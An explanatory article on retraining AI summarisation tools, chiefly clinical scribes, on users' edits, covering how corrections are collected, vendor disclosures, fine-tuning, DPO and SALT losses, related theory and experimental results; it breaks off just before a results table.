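# Retraining summarisation tools on user corrections: benefits and risks

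## How summarisation tools collect and reuse corrections

Summarisation tools turn a long source, such as a conversation, a transcript or a file of records, into a short text. Most now use a large language model, a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in huge quantities of text. These models leave things out and sometimes make things up, so the tool normally shows its user a draft before anyone relies on it, and the user changes whatever seems wrong. The company behind the tool can ignore those changes, or store them and train the next version of the model on them.

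Here, an edit, or correction, is any change, right or wrong, that a user makes to a draft. The edited summary is the whole text the user finally keeps, including unchanged sentences.

### One note through the loop

Most of the published evidence comes from clinical scribes, tools that draft a note from the audio of a medical consultation. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes the usual sequence. A microphone captures the conversation, speech recognition turns it into a transcript, and a language model drafts the note, sometimes with access to the patient's existing record. The clinician then reviews and approves the draft, and the final version goes into the health record. Most errors in these drafts are omissions. The review cites figures of 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted and 1.47%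 of note sentences hallucinated, meaning that the model wrote something the source does not contain.

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) includes some examples from a scribe made by the company Abridge. In one, the doctor mentions gemfibrozil (a drug for blood fats), 600 mg twice a day, and then fish oil, two capsules twice a day. The model's draft read "Fish oil." The user changed it to "Fish oil 2 capsules twice a day." The tool then had three texts: the source, the draft and the edited summary. It did not log keystrokes, so the researchers recovered the edit afterwards by lining up the draft and the edited summary word by word. The edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the edited summary, is five words.

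In two more excerpts, the model drafted "chest pain" for both patients, although one still had it and the other did not. Users changed the drafts to "Confirms chest pain" and "Denies chest pain". Each correction gives a developer a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same source with the better one marked.

Developers can use such examples for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Yao and colleagues started with a summariser trained on 52,000 doctor-patient conversations and fine-tuned it on 1,279 edited snippets from 70 notes by seven physicians. When a company fine-tunes the model in a live product and releases the result, users edit the new model's drafts and the company can train on those edits too, which creates a retraining loop. In many products, every customer uses the same model weights (the learned numbers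 that determine what the model writes), so a cardiologist's edits this month can alter the notes a paediatrician gets next year.

Whether that is good for the paediatrician depends partly on whether the edit was grounded, meaning supported by the source the model received. The fish-oil edit was grounded because the doctor spoke the dose aloud. If the user had added a laboratory result that arrived after the visit, the edit might have been true and important, but no model could have derived it from the conversation. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Feedback* that training on such edits risks teaching a model to invent results. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes from one deployed scribe contain at least one ungrounded edit.

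The gemfibrozil appears in neither the draft nor the edited summary. Perhaps another line of the note covers it. But if the user missed it, the model learns from the stored example to leave out a drug. Errors like this in training examples are called label noise.

Retraining can also change the model itself in two ways, called forgetting and drift. Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during training on new data, as when a scribe fine-tuned on cardiology edits starts to write worse dermatology notes. Yao and colleagues took this risk seriously because their edited data differed from the original set. Its transcripts came from speech recognition rather than people, and its conversations averaged 20 minutes rather than nine. Drift happens more slowly, over repeated rounds of retraining. If users tend to delete words like "possibly" to save space, the next model writes fewer of them and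 users trim a few more. After several rounds, without anyone having chosen it, the notes sound more certain than the doctors were.

### What a deployed tool can record

Edits are one of several kinds of user feedback. Abridge separates explicit feedback, such as star ratings and reports of specific errors, from implicit feedback, which includes edits to notes and clinicians' follow-up questions to its decision-support software.

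Ratings are easy to count, but they do not show which sentence displeased the user, and few users leave them. Oberst, Liang and Lipton report in *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, an undated Abridge white paper, that the system handles hundreds of thousands of encounters a week and collected tens of thousands of star ratings over three months. If the volume was steady, users rated at most a few per cent of notes.

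Complaints carry more detail. Abridge's *Report a Spelling Error in a Generated Note* asks users who find a misspelt word to choose a star rating and type in both the wrong and the right spelling. The company's staff review all submissions. Free-text comments can also expose failures that nobody had thought to test for. Oberst and colleagues give the example of an infant's visit, where the note has to distinguish the parent, who speaks, from the patient, who doesn't.

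Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, call an untouched draft an "empty edit" and give it a cost of zero, the best possible score. This is reasonable if the user read the draft and found nothing to change. But the three stored texts would be the same if a clinician had signed the draft without reading it.

### Paid comparisons and unpaid edits

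Researchers trained summarisers on human judgements before the products that now collect edits existed. Yao and colleagues describe how Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 gathered people's judgements of competing summaries, trained a reward function to predict those judgements, and then trained the summariser to score well on it. The method became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, when OpenAI used it for ChatGPT. Misra and colleagues point out that people do not label pairs of responses of their own accord, so developers have to pay annotators and usually have to check the quality of their labels.

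Unlike annotators, users edit text they are already working on and need to be usable, and Misra and colleagues infer from this that the edits will be of reasonable quality. In the usual annotation set-up, the model writes both of the texts being compared, whereas an edit pairs the model's text with a person's reworked version, which can contain things the model would never have produced.

User edits appeal to developers because they accumulate as long as people use the tool, and they come from specialists whose time would be expensive or impossible to buy for annotation. Edits also show where a draft fell short, which a score for the whole summary cannot do. They capture preferences that users never state. Most people are not prompt engineers, as Misra and colleagues observe, and may not know what they prefer until they see a draft that violates their preferences.

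Developers don't pay for these edits, but users spend time making them. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. More importantly, users want a note that is good enough to sign, which is not the same as a clean training example. Yao and colleagues gave their users no instructions that might have made the data more useful for research, because the editing screen was meant for finishing notes quickly. Developers who retrain on edits assume that a change someone made because they needed the text is also a good example for the model to learn from, and much of the dispute over retraining is about that assumption.

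### One user or everyone

A stored edit can join the training data for the shared model, where it affects every user. Or it can stay with the person who made it, as a setting, a saved instruction or a memory of past notes that the tool consults the next time that person asks for a draft. Misra and colleagues allow for both in their theory, writing that edits from many users teach general preferences, while edits from one person or group teach the preferences of that person or group.

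The choice between retraining a shared model and storing per-user settings matters most for personal edits, which reflect the taste of one user or group. Some doctors prefer bullet points to paragraphs, for example, or "y.o." to "year old". When users disagree, a shared model can satisfy only some of them, whereas a per-user setting satisfies each without affecting the rest. But if a summary reports chest pain that the patient denied, every user would want that fixed, and storing the correction only in one doctor's settings would leave colleagues to make it themselves.

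How useful an edit is also depends on who makes it. The people who edit the output of clinical scribe software are among the most expert. Microsoft requires customers of its clinical scribe, Dragon Copilot, to restrict the tool to qualified members of a patient's care team, and an authorised clinician must review the output and sign the note. But in the Abridge data, human scribes rather than doctors made some of the edits.

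Meeting recaps have no equivalent of the signature. Anyone who organised or attended the meeting may tidy the text, relying on memory as much as on the transcript, and may have an interest in how the recap describes what they promised. Support agents, caseworkers, lawyers or hospital staff edit case summaries, which condense a customer's, client's or patient's file. These editors often know the trade but may not have read the whole file, which is why they wanted a summary. The least expert editors are lay users, such as a patient who records a visit on a phone and has no training to judge the medical content.

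### What the vendors disclose

Few companies publicly describe what they do with an edit after the user saves it. The statements below come from makers of clinical scribes, so they are not evidence of how meeting or case-summary tools handle edits.

Microsoft gives the plainest account of how it reuses corrections. One version of its *Privacy whitepaper* for Dragon Copilot states that the tool tracks clinicians' changes and that they are "used to further finetune the AI models". Another version adds that Microsoft collects the changes and the signed note, sends selected material, including corrections, to a research environment, anonymises it within 90 days, and trains its models only on anonymised data. Both versions come from unofficial copies, so their wording deserves some caution. *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*, on Microsoft's own site, confirms that the company de-identifies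 or pseudonymises data for model improvement but does not mention edits. Microsoft also keeps dictation for 180 days to adapt the tool's voice recognition, not its note writing, to the individual user.

It is less clear whether Abridge trains its models on users' edits. Oberst and colleagues write that edits provide "a rich signal for modeling purposes", which suggests training but does not quite state it, and the company's later blog post on evaluation presents edits as a way to monitor quality. Abridge also takes a perpetual licence from clinicians to use the content they upload for any purpose that its privacy policy and the law allow. That seems to leave room for training but does not show that it takes place. The company certainly studies the question. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned research models on real edits from Abridge users, and Jeong and colleagues, several of them at Abridge,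 have since published a warning against doing so naively. For patients who use its separate consumer app, Abridge reserves the right to use de-identified material derived from their content to improve the service.

Other vendors describe different practices. In *Leadership Voices*, an interview with its own executives, DeepScribe says that its AI learns from a clinician's past notes and edits, and it presents this as personalisation for that clinician. It is unclear whether the same edits also reach a shared model. Kelly (2026), in *Fine-tuning a clinical AI model to frontier parity*, describes how the scribe company Heidi trains the model behind its clinical search product on clinicians' choices between two answers shown side by side. This is feedback from real users, but Kelly does not discuss edits to notes. iScribe, a smaller vendor, says that it uses recordings to understand customers'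 preferences and returns no data to the language models.

Data retention policies limit what any of these companies can do later. O'Kane and colleagues note that products differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts, and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients, but a developer who kept only the draft and the edited summary can no longer check whether an added sentence had any basis in the conversation.

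### Three positions

People who agree that edits contain useful information disagree about how to use them. Some would train the shared model on edited summaries more or less as users leave them, reasoning that people who need a text will mostly improve it. Others would train only on edits that the source supports and that users in general would want. A third group would leave the shared model's weights unchanged and use edits in other ways, such as adjusting one user's settings or finding faults for developers to fix by other means.

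## How an edit becomes a training signal

Training on edits, filtered or not, means using them to change the model's weights. The usual way is to define a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example, and then adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. The methods below differ mainly in their loss, and each loss uses a different part of the stored record.

Some notation helps. Write $x$ for the source, $y$ for the draft and $y'$ for the edited summary. A language model $\pi$ writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model would write exactly $y$ when given $x$. These products are tiny, so the formulas use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

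$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.

### Copying the edited summary

The simplest method treats the edited summary as the right answer and throws the draft away. This is supervised fine-tuning, and with $n$ stored edits its loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

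The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the edited summaries, and training raises that probability. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the summed loss, while a token given 0.1 adds about 2.3, so training mostly affects words the model had rated unlikely.

Because this loss is computed without the draft, it treats a word the user typed exactly like a word the user left alone. In the Abridge data, Yao and colleagues found that users had changed only about 6% of tokens. The rest were the model's own words, and fine-tuning teaches the model to write them again, which is fine if the user read them. Yao and colleagues also object that ordinary fine-tuning gives important and unimportant errors the same weight. For example, a wrong dose counts the same as a misplaced comma if each is a single token.

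Misra and colleagues point out a different weakness. If users only partly improve a draft, a model trained to copy their edited summaries learns to write partly improved drafts.

### Treating edits as a cost

A developer can instead keep the draft and reduce the edit to a single number, its edit distance $c_i = \Delta(y_i, y'_i)$. The model then writes many drafts, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards those with a small edit distance.

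Nobody has edited these new drafts, so their cost has to come from a prediction. The developer first fits a cost model $f$ to the stored examples, choosing the function with the smallest average squared error:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i, y_i) - c_i\big)^2$$

Training then looks for the language model $\pi$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(x, y)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

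where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before retraining and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sources and over the drafts that $\pi$ writes for them. The second term grows as the new model strays from the old one, and the developer sets $\beta$ to decide how much straying to tolerate.

The cost model was trained only on the old model's drafts, so its estimates can be badly wrong for unfamiliar text, and reinforcement learning tends to find the texts whose cost the model underestimates. Misra and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic estimate. They consider every cost function that fits the stored data about equally well and assign each draft the highest cost that any of them predicts. The method works in theory, but they call it computationally impractical in general and did not test it.

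Edit distance also measures how much the user changed, but not what they changed. Replacing "confirms" with "denies" counts as a one-word edit, and so does replacing "patient" with "pt".

### Preferring the edited summary to the draft

Preference learning uses both texts. It takes the edit as evidence that $y'$ is better than $y$, without assuming that $y'$ is as good as it could be. The version that both Yao and Misra tested is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For one preference pair the loss is

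$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the edited summary has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the draft. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the difference between them to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the edited summary's log ratio rises relative to the draft's. These log ratios replace the separate reward model that earlier forms of RLHF had to train.

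At the start of training, neither probability has changed, so the difference is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the edited summary and halves that of the draft, the difference becomes $\log 4$ and, with $\beta = 0.5$, the loss drops to about 0.41.

If the user changed nothing, $y$ and $y'$ are the same text and the two logarithms cancel. The loss stays at 0.69 whatever the model does, so DPO learns nothing from untouched drafts. This excludes drafts that users signed without reading, but it also excludes the ones they read and approved, whereas supervised fine-tuning reinforces both.

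### Why near-identical pairs are awkward

In ordinary RLHF, annotators compare two texts that can differ throughout, but a draft summary and the user's edited version share most of their words. Yao and colleagues argue that this makes DPO a poor fit for edits, because DPO penalises the whole rejected summary when the user objected to only a few words.

When the loss is split by token, the terms before the first change cancel because the two texts are identical up to that point. After the change, even the words the user kept have different contexts, since they follow the error in the draft and the correction in the edited summary. DPO pushes their probabilities down in the first context and up in the second. If the user corrected only the second word of a 200-word note, the model gets 198 pairs of opposite pushes in nearly identical contexts. These mostly cancel, but what remains can obscure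 the training signal from the corrected word.

The loss also depends only on how the edited summary's probability changes relative to the draft's. In the example above, the edited summary became twice as likely. If its probability had halved while the draft's fell to an eighth of its original value, the difference would still be $\log 4$ and the loss would still be 0.41. When two texts overlap heavily, lowering the probability of one can easily lower the other's too, and the lost probability goes to texts that no user has seen.

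*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives some mathematical reason to think that similar pairs also get too much influence. DPO's weight updates are large when the model favours the rejected text more than the reference model did, or when it assigns both texts a low probability. According to the paper's analysis, pairs with a low edit distance may meet both conditions, and wrongly labelled pairs probably meet the first. An edit that made the summary worse could therefore move the weights more than a good one.

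Evidence from translation is more encouraging. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) pairs machine translations with human-corrected versions. The base model had no strong preference between the two. After fine-tuning on the corrected English–German translations, it preferred the corrected versions in the training examples but not in new ones. Training with IPO or dCPO, two relatives of DPO, produced a preference that carried over to new examples, and the model favoured the corrected version in up to 68% of test pairs.

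*DCRM* (2025) treats similarity as an advantage. It hypothesises that the best preference pairs have many wanted differences and few differences overall. This seems right for an edit that only corrects a dose, because the pair contains no other difference for the model to learn. Yao and colleagues object to the loss rather than the data. A near-identical pair can be very informative, but a loss that scores whole texts doesn't use the most useful fact about the pair, which is where the two texts differ.

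### Training word by word

Yao and colleagues designed Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training (SALT) to use that fact. It lowers the probability of words the user deleted or replaced, reinforces words the user kept, and raises the probability of words the user added.

In their example, a user changes the draft "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". SALT first matches the corresponding words using the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which two biologists published in 1970 for comparing proteins. The algorithm inserts gaps into both sequences to find the alignment with the highest score, adding points for matches and subtracting points for gaps and mismatches. The first three columns below show the resulting alignment, taken from the blog post *Aligning LLMs using Human Edits*. The other two show which loss applies to each word, where $p$ is the model's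 probability for that word given the source and the preceding words of the same text.

| Draft | Edited summary | Mark | Loss on the draft's word | Loss on the edited summary's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | patient | kept | $-\log p$ | $-\log p$ |
| – | doesn't | inserted | – | $-\log p$ |
| – | want | inserted | – | $-\log p$ |
| – | to | inserted | – | $-\log p$ |
| takes | take | substituted | $-\log(1-p)$ | $-\log p$ |
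| one | – | deleted | $-\log(1-p)$ | – |
| aspirin | aspirin | kept | $-\log p$ | $-\log p$ |
| daily | – | deleted | $-\log(1-p)$ | – |

The likelihood loss, $-\log p$, is the one from supervised fine-tuning, and it shrinks as the word becomes more probable. The unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$, does the opposite. If the model gives "daily" a probability of 0.9 the penalty is about 2.3, and at 0.1 it is about 0.1. The full loss adds up both columns:

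$$L_{\text{SALT}} = \underbrace{\sum_{\text{kept}} -\log p \;+\; w_1\sum_{\text{deleted or replaced}} -\log(1-p)}_{\text{draft}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{kept}} -\log p \;+\; w_2\sum_{\text{added}} -\log p}_{\text{edited summary}}$$

The developer can use the positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ to emphasise the user's deletions or additions. In practice, the method works on tokens, not whole words.

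This version follows the method's stated aims because the printed equations contradict them. The paper's second equation attaches the penalty $-\log(1-p)$ to the words the user added, which would teach the model to avoid "doesn't". But Yao and colleagues aim, among other things, to raise the probability of added words, and their experiments section describes likelihood training on the edited summary and unlikelihood training on the draft. Their appendix also gives deleted words a weight of −1, which would turn the printed penalty into a reward. The mistake is probably only in the notation, but it could mislead anyone who reimplements SALT without checking the signs.

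Even the corrected method has odd side effects. The draft's "aspirin" counts as kept, so SALT reinforces it after the words "patient takes one", which the user had just rejected. Yao and colleagues also warn that complex edits can cause alignment errors, which reward and penalise the wrong tokens. Moving text is an obvious example, because the alignment keeps both texts in order. If a user moves a sentence from the top of a note to the bottom, it appears as a deletion in one place and an insertion in the other. SALT then penalises every word of the sentence in its old position, although the user disputed none of them.

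User edits are scarce, so Yao and colleagues also made substitutes, which they call imitation edits. They treated summaries that people had written from scratch as edits of the model's drafts. These summaries differed from the drafts in 46% of tokens, compared with 6% for real edits. To avoid penalising nearly everything in the drafts, the researchers ignored isolated one-token changes, which are often punctuation or plural endings, and dropped examples in which more than 60% of the draft's tokens had changed. This lowered the share of changed tokens to 19% and removed about a fifth of the data. Using the one-token filter on real edits would be riskier, since a single token can determine whether a summary confirms or denies a symptom.

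A more recent method drops the penalties and trains only on the replacements. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* by Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), a script or a second language model finds the first point at which a model's written reasoning breaks an instruction, such as one to reason in Chinese. It replaces fewer than two tokens there on average, and the first model continues from the corrected text. This repeats until the reasoning complies. The loss $-\log p$ applies only to the replacement tokens, and a separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour elsewhere.

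Both methods trained on the same texts, which makes the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning unusually direct. Fine-tuning on every token raised compliance from 13% to 40%, while training on only the replaced tokens raised it to 87%. Training on only the replaced tokens also lowered accuracy on a hard mathematics benchmark from 61% to 57%, while fine-tuning on every token left it at 61%. These were reasoning tasks and no user made any of the edits, so the figures do not carry over to summaries, but they suggest that the choice of which tokens the loss covers matters a great deal. Yakovleva and colleagues also wrote out a DPO version of their method, but left the comparison for later work.

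Jeong and colleagues criticise SALT for assuming that every clinician's edit is a suitable training target. The criticism applies to all the methods above, since none of their formulas contains a term for whether the edit was right. More precise training may make a bad edit more harmful. If a user deletes a drug the patient takes, SALT penalises the name of that drug directly.

### A theory of when each method works

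In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Misra and colleagues ask how close a model can get to the ideal by copying edited summaries, learning preferences or minimising a predicted cost. Their analysis does not cover SALT.

"Ideal" has a particular meaning here. Let $c(x, y)$ be the average edit distance that users would produce if the model showed them the draft $y$. The ideal model $\pi^*$ minimises this cost, plus the same $\beta$ penalty as before for moving away from the old model. It has the form

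$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal model is the old model adjusted to give more probability to texts that users would mostly leave unedited. Its definition does not include accuracy, so if all users deleted the word "possibly", the ideal model would rarely write it, however uncertain the doctor had been.

The theory then needs an assumption about users. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user who sees the draft $y$ turns it into $y'$. The balance equation requires that, for any two texts,

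$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If the ideal model is thirty times as likely to write "denies chest pain" as "chest pain", users must be thirty times as likely to change "chest pain" to "denies chest pain" as to make the reverse change. The equation can therefore hold even when users make mistakes, but it fixes how rare each mistake must be compared with the matching correction.

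Misra and colleagues also assume that, for any draft, the user has a probability of at least $\gamma$ of editing it into the best response, meaning the one the ideal model is most likely to write. More thorough editors have a higher $\gamma$.

These assumptions lead to the contraction lemma:

$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi^* \rVert_{\text{TV}} \le (1-\gamma)\,\lVert \pi - \pi^* \rVert_{\text{TV}}$$

Here $q \circ \pi$ stands for the summaries that result when users edit drafts written by the model $\pi$. The bars denote total variation distance, which is 0 when two models write every text with the same probability and 1 when they never write the same text. By the lemma, editing shrinks the distance to the ideal by at least a factor of $1-\gamma$.

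The proof starts with the case where the ideal model writes the drafts. The balance equation then makes edits from any text to any other exactly as common as edits in the opposite direction, so editing leaves the overall mix of texts unchanged. Whether the drafts come from the ideal model or an ordinary one, a share $\gamma$ of the edits ends at the same best response regardless of the draft. That share cannot preserve any difference between the two models, so only the remaining $1-\gamma$ can.

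If a model is at a distance of 0.5 from the ideal, a thorough editor with $\gamma = 0.6$ brings its summaries to within $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ of the ideal. A light editor with $\gamma = 0.1$ may leave them at a distance of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

A model that copies the edited summaries perfectly ends up at the same distance as those summaries, so the guarantee for supervised fine-tuning has a floor. More edits help the model copy its users more exactly but do not make those users more thorough. To get below the floor, the developer has to release the retrained model and collect new edits of its better drafts. A second round lowers the bound to 0.08 for the thorough editor and to about 0.41 for the light one. Each round also adds some error, because the model learns from a limited sample. To keep that error shrinking as fast as the distance, the algorithm that Misra and colleagues analyse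 needs more edits each round. At $\gamma = 0.6$, each round needs at least six times as many as the last.

Preference learning has no such floor. Under the balance equation, the direction of an edit follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options. Given that $y$ and $y'$ are the two texts in a stored pair, the probability that $y'$ is the edited one is

$$\sigma\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

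DPO relies on this kind of data. The edits must improve the draft more often than not, but they don't have to fix every fault. A user who fixes one fault per draft and leaves three can still be a good source of preferences, even though the edited drafts are poor examples to imitate. The stored pairs must also be informative about the texts the retrained model will write, a property called coverage. DPO needs more edits as coverage gets worse. Misra and colleagues expect coverage to be good when the new model stays close to the old one.

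Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of coverage. The old model must already write good drafts some of the time. In the theory, the measure of this coverage is the average of $(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2$ over the old model's drafts, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the old one. If the ideal model always wrote a summary that the old model produced 1% of the time, the average would be 100. The number of edits needed to learn the cost function rises in proportion to this average, and also rises with the complexity of the function.

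Fine-tuning on edited summaries works best when editors are thorough or the old model was already close to ideal, because the error left after one round is then small enough for the developer to accept. Preference learning works best when editors change little but the pairs of drafts and edits cover the relevant texts well. Reinforcement learning works best in a narrower case, when the conditions for both other methods fail but the old model sometimes writes good drafts and the edit cost follows a simple rule, such as a weighted sum of a few features.

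The guarantees for fine-tuning and preference learning hold only if users behave as the balance equation requires. Misra and colleagues assume this without measuring it. They give a strange example of a user who satisfies the equation, one who picks the best response with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise picks at random from all possible responses, ignoring the draft. The example proves that the assumption is consistent, but not that a clinician at the end of a shift edits that way. The guarantee for reinforcement learning does not require the balance equation, but like the others, it measures success by edits avoided.

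The condition on $\gamma$ is also very demanding if taken literally. There are very many good ways to word a 300-word note, and the chance that a user writes exactly the one the ideal model ranks highest is close to zero. With $\gamma$ near zero, the contraction lemma guarantees almost nothing. The theory is probably more useful for understanding what makes each method fail than for calculating numbers for a real product.

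### Combining the methods

Since each method fails under different conditions, Misra and colleagues propose two ways of using several together. The first, early ensembling, trains one model on the sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The DPO term trains the model to prefer the edited summary to the draft. The fine-tuning term raises the probability of the edited summary itself, which counteracts DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both texts. However, the developer has to choose the weight $\lambda$ before release, and a value that suits the users in the training data may not suit later users.

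Late ensembling puts off the choice. The developer trains several models separately, for example one by fine-tuning, one by DPO and one on the combined loss, and keeps all of them in service. For each new source, a bandit algorithm picks the model that will write the draft. The name comes from the problem of a gambler facing a row of slot machines, who must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out to be better. The algorithm tries each model once and from then on picks the one with the lowest value of

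$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}}$$

where $N(\pi)$ is the number of drafts the model has written so far, $C(\pi)$ is their total edit cost and $t$ is the number of the current round. The first term is the model's average cost. The second is a discount for models that the algorithm has rarely tried, and $\alpha$ sets its size.

Suppose in round 100 one model has an average cost of 0.40 over about 80 drafts and another has 0.50 over about 20. With $\alpha = 1$ their scores are roughly 0.16 and 0.02, so the second model writes the next draft despite its higher average cost. Its discount shrinks as it writes more drafts, and if they keep needing more edits, the first model goes back to writing most of them.

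This lets the system adapt, without further training, to users who differ from those in the training data. In tests with simulated users, the approach had the smallest worst-case shortfall of the methods compared. However, it uses weaker models for some drafts, so a developer who already knew which model was best would do better to use that one alone. Because the algorithm compares models by edit cost, it would also favour a model whose drafts users tended to sign without reading.

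## The case for retraining on user edits

Developers who train the shared model on edited summaries more or less as users leave them can tolerate some wrong edits, as long as edits are right often enough, and cheap and plentiful enough, for the retrained model to beat the old one.

### Why edits should make good training data

The main argument is that users have more reason than annotators to get a summary right. Misra and colleagues write that a user "has a stake in solving their own problem". A doctor who signs a note with the wrong dose may be held responsible for the result, whereas an annotator who marks the worse of two summaries as better loses nothing.

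Some evidence for this comes from Airbnb, where a language model drafts replies for customer support agents. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared judgements that agents made during live cases with judgements the company had gathered offline. Reviewers checked whether each judgement conflicted with what the agent sent to the customer. For preferences between two drafts, agreement was 0.83 live and 0.64 offline. For the relevance of help documents, it was 0.92 live and 0.44 offline. The two groups of judgements also came from different software, so the agents' stake in the case may explain only part of the gap. The agents were deliberately labelling rather than editing, so the Airbnb results are not direct evidence about edits.

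The second argument is scale, since edits accumulate with every use of the tool. Yao and colleagues had 1,279 training examples in 2023. Morse, Gilbert and colleagues had about 130,000 pairs of drafts and edited notes in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025). The pairs came from a scribe that the telehealth company Included Health had launched in November 2024.

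Training on real use also removes a mismatch between training and deployment. Developers who build training examples have to guess what users will give the tool and want from it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe this problem for coding tools: "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." Paid annotators don't fully solve the problem, because they follow the developer's guidelines, which may not match what users care about.

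Yao and colleagues assume that users will forgive a model's mistakes unless it keeps repeating them. If an AI scribe never learns from users' edits, a cardiologist may have to make the same correction every working day.

### Real edits to clinical notes

The 2023 experiments at Abridge tested these ideas on real edits. They used two sizes of T5 and, for one comparison, a 117-million-parameter GPT-2, all tiny models by current standards. The data came from 215 transcripts of visits to ten physicians. Nobody told the doctors and scribes how to edit. Yao and colleagues trained on 70 of the notes and kept the other 145 for evaluation, including those of three physicians whose edits were not used in training.

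ROUGE-1 measures how many single words a summary shares with a reference text, here the edited summary. The model retrained with plain fine-tuning scored 57.77 out of 100, and the one retrained with SALT, which also penalises the words users deleted, scored 58.39. Adding replay, which mixes some of the model's original training data into the new data, raised SALT's score to 60.43. The mix was one old example for every two new ones. The three methods ranked in the same order on a separate score for shared medical terms.

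Replay seems to have mattered more than SALT's word-by-word loss. Plain fine-tuning with ordinary replay scored 59.57, a gain of 1.8 points, while SALT without replay gained only 0.6. Retraining without replay also made the models worse on their original dataset.

All these comparisons are between retrained models. Yao and colleagues give no ROUGE score on the edited notes for the original model, because they consider the comparison unfair. Users made the edited notes by lightly changing that model's drafts, so the drafts would share most of their words with the edited notes even if the few changed words included every serious error.

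To compare the models with the old one, the researchers had GPT-4 rank summaries from four models on 500 examples. On the users' notes, it preferred the SALT model without replay to the other three, including the old model. GPT-4 saw the conversation snippet and a reference summary, which was probably the edited summary. If so, a model could rank highly just by resembling the edits, even if they were wrong. Privacy rules prevented human judges from seeing these notes. Two medical students ranked summaries for 25 examples from the original dataset, and their ranking agreed with GPT-4's on that dataset.

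The study is better evidence about how to retrain than about whether to retrain. It offers decent evidence that a developer who retrains should use the draft as well as the edited summary. Its only evidence that the retrained model wrote better notes than the old one is a single language model's rankings.

Before-and-after scores are available for imitation edits, which are summaries that people wrote from scratch. On new conversations, ROUGE-1 rose from 36.01 to 36.09 with plain fine-tuning, 36.57 with SALT, and 36.74 with SALT and replay. These gains are small, and the one from plain fine-tuning is close to zero.

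Yao and colleagues also counted how often the retrained models repeated words that users had deleted. SALT repeated about 5% fewer of them than plain fine-tuning did. It also produced 7% fewer of the words users had added, but 7% more of the added medical terms, which probably matter more in a clinical note. Another version, trained only on the drafts and not on the corrections, learned what to avoid but not what to write instead. It repeated 17% fewer deleted words but produced 18% fewer of the added ones.

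The comparison with DPO used the small GPT-2 model. On a scale from 0 to 1, ROUGE-1 was 0.381 for plain fine-tuning, 0.394 for SALT, and 0.379 or 0.372 for DPO, depending on its settings. The better DPO setting beat plain fine-tuning on some other measures of overlap but never beat SALT.

### Simulated edits to summaries

Outsiders cannot easily repeat such work because, as Jeong and colleagues note, clinicians' edits to the output of deployed tools are not publicly available. Misra and colleagues used simulated users instead. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, summarised articles from four domains. A larger model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user and edited each summary to fit a list of preferences for the article's domain, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The summariser saw neither the list nor the name of the domain, so it had to infer from the article which style to use.

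A "strong" simulated user applied every preference on the list, while a "weak" one applied a few at random each time, like a person who fixes only the most annoying fault. The researchers collected 20,000 edits from each, trained separate models on the two sets, and tested all of them on 200 examples with the strong user.

The table gives the average edit cost, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the draft. A value of 1 means the user made as many changes as the draft had words. In the last two columns, a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user during testing.

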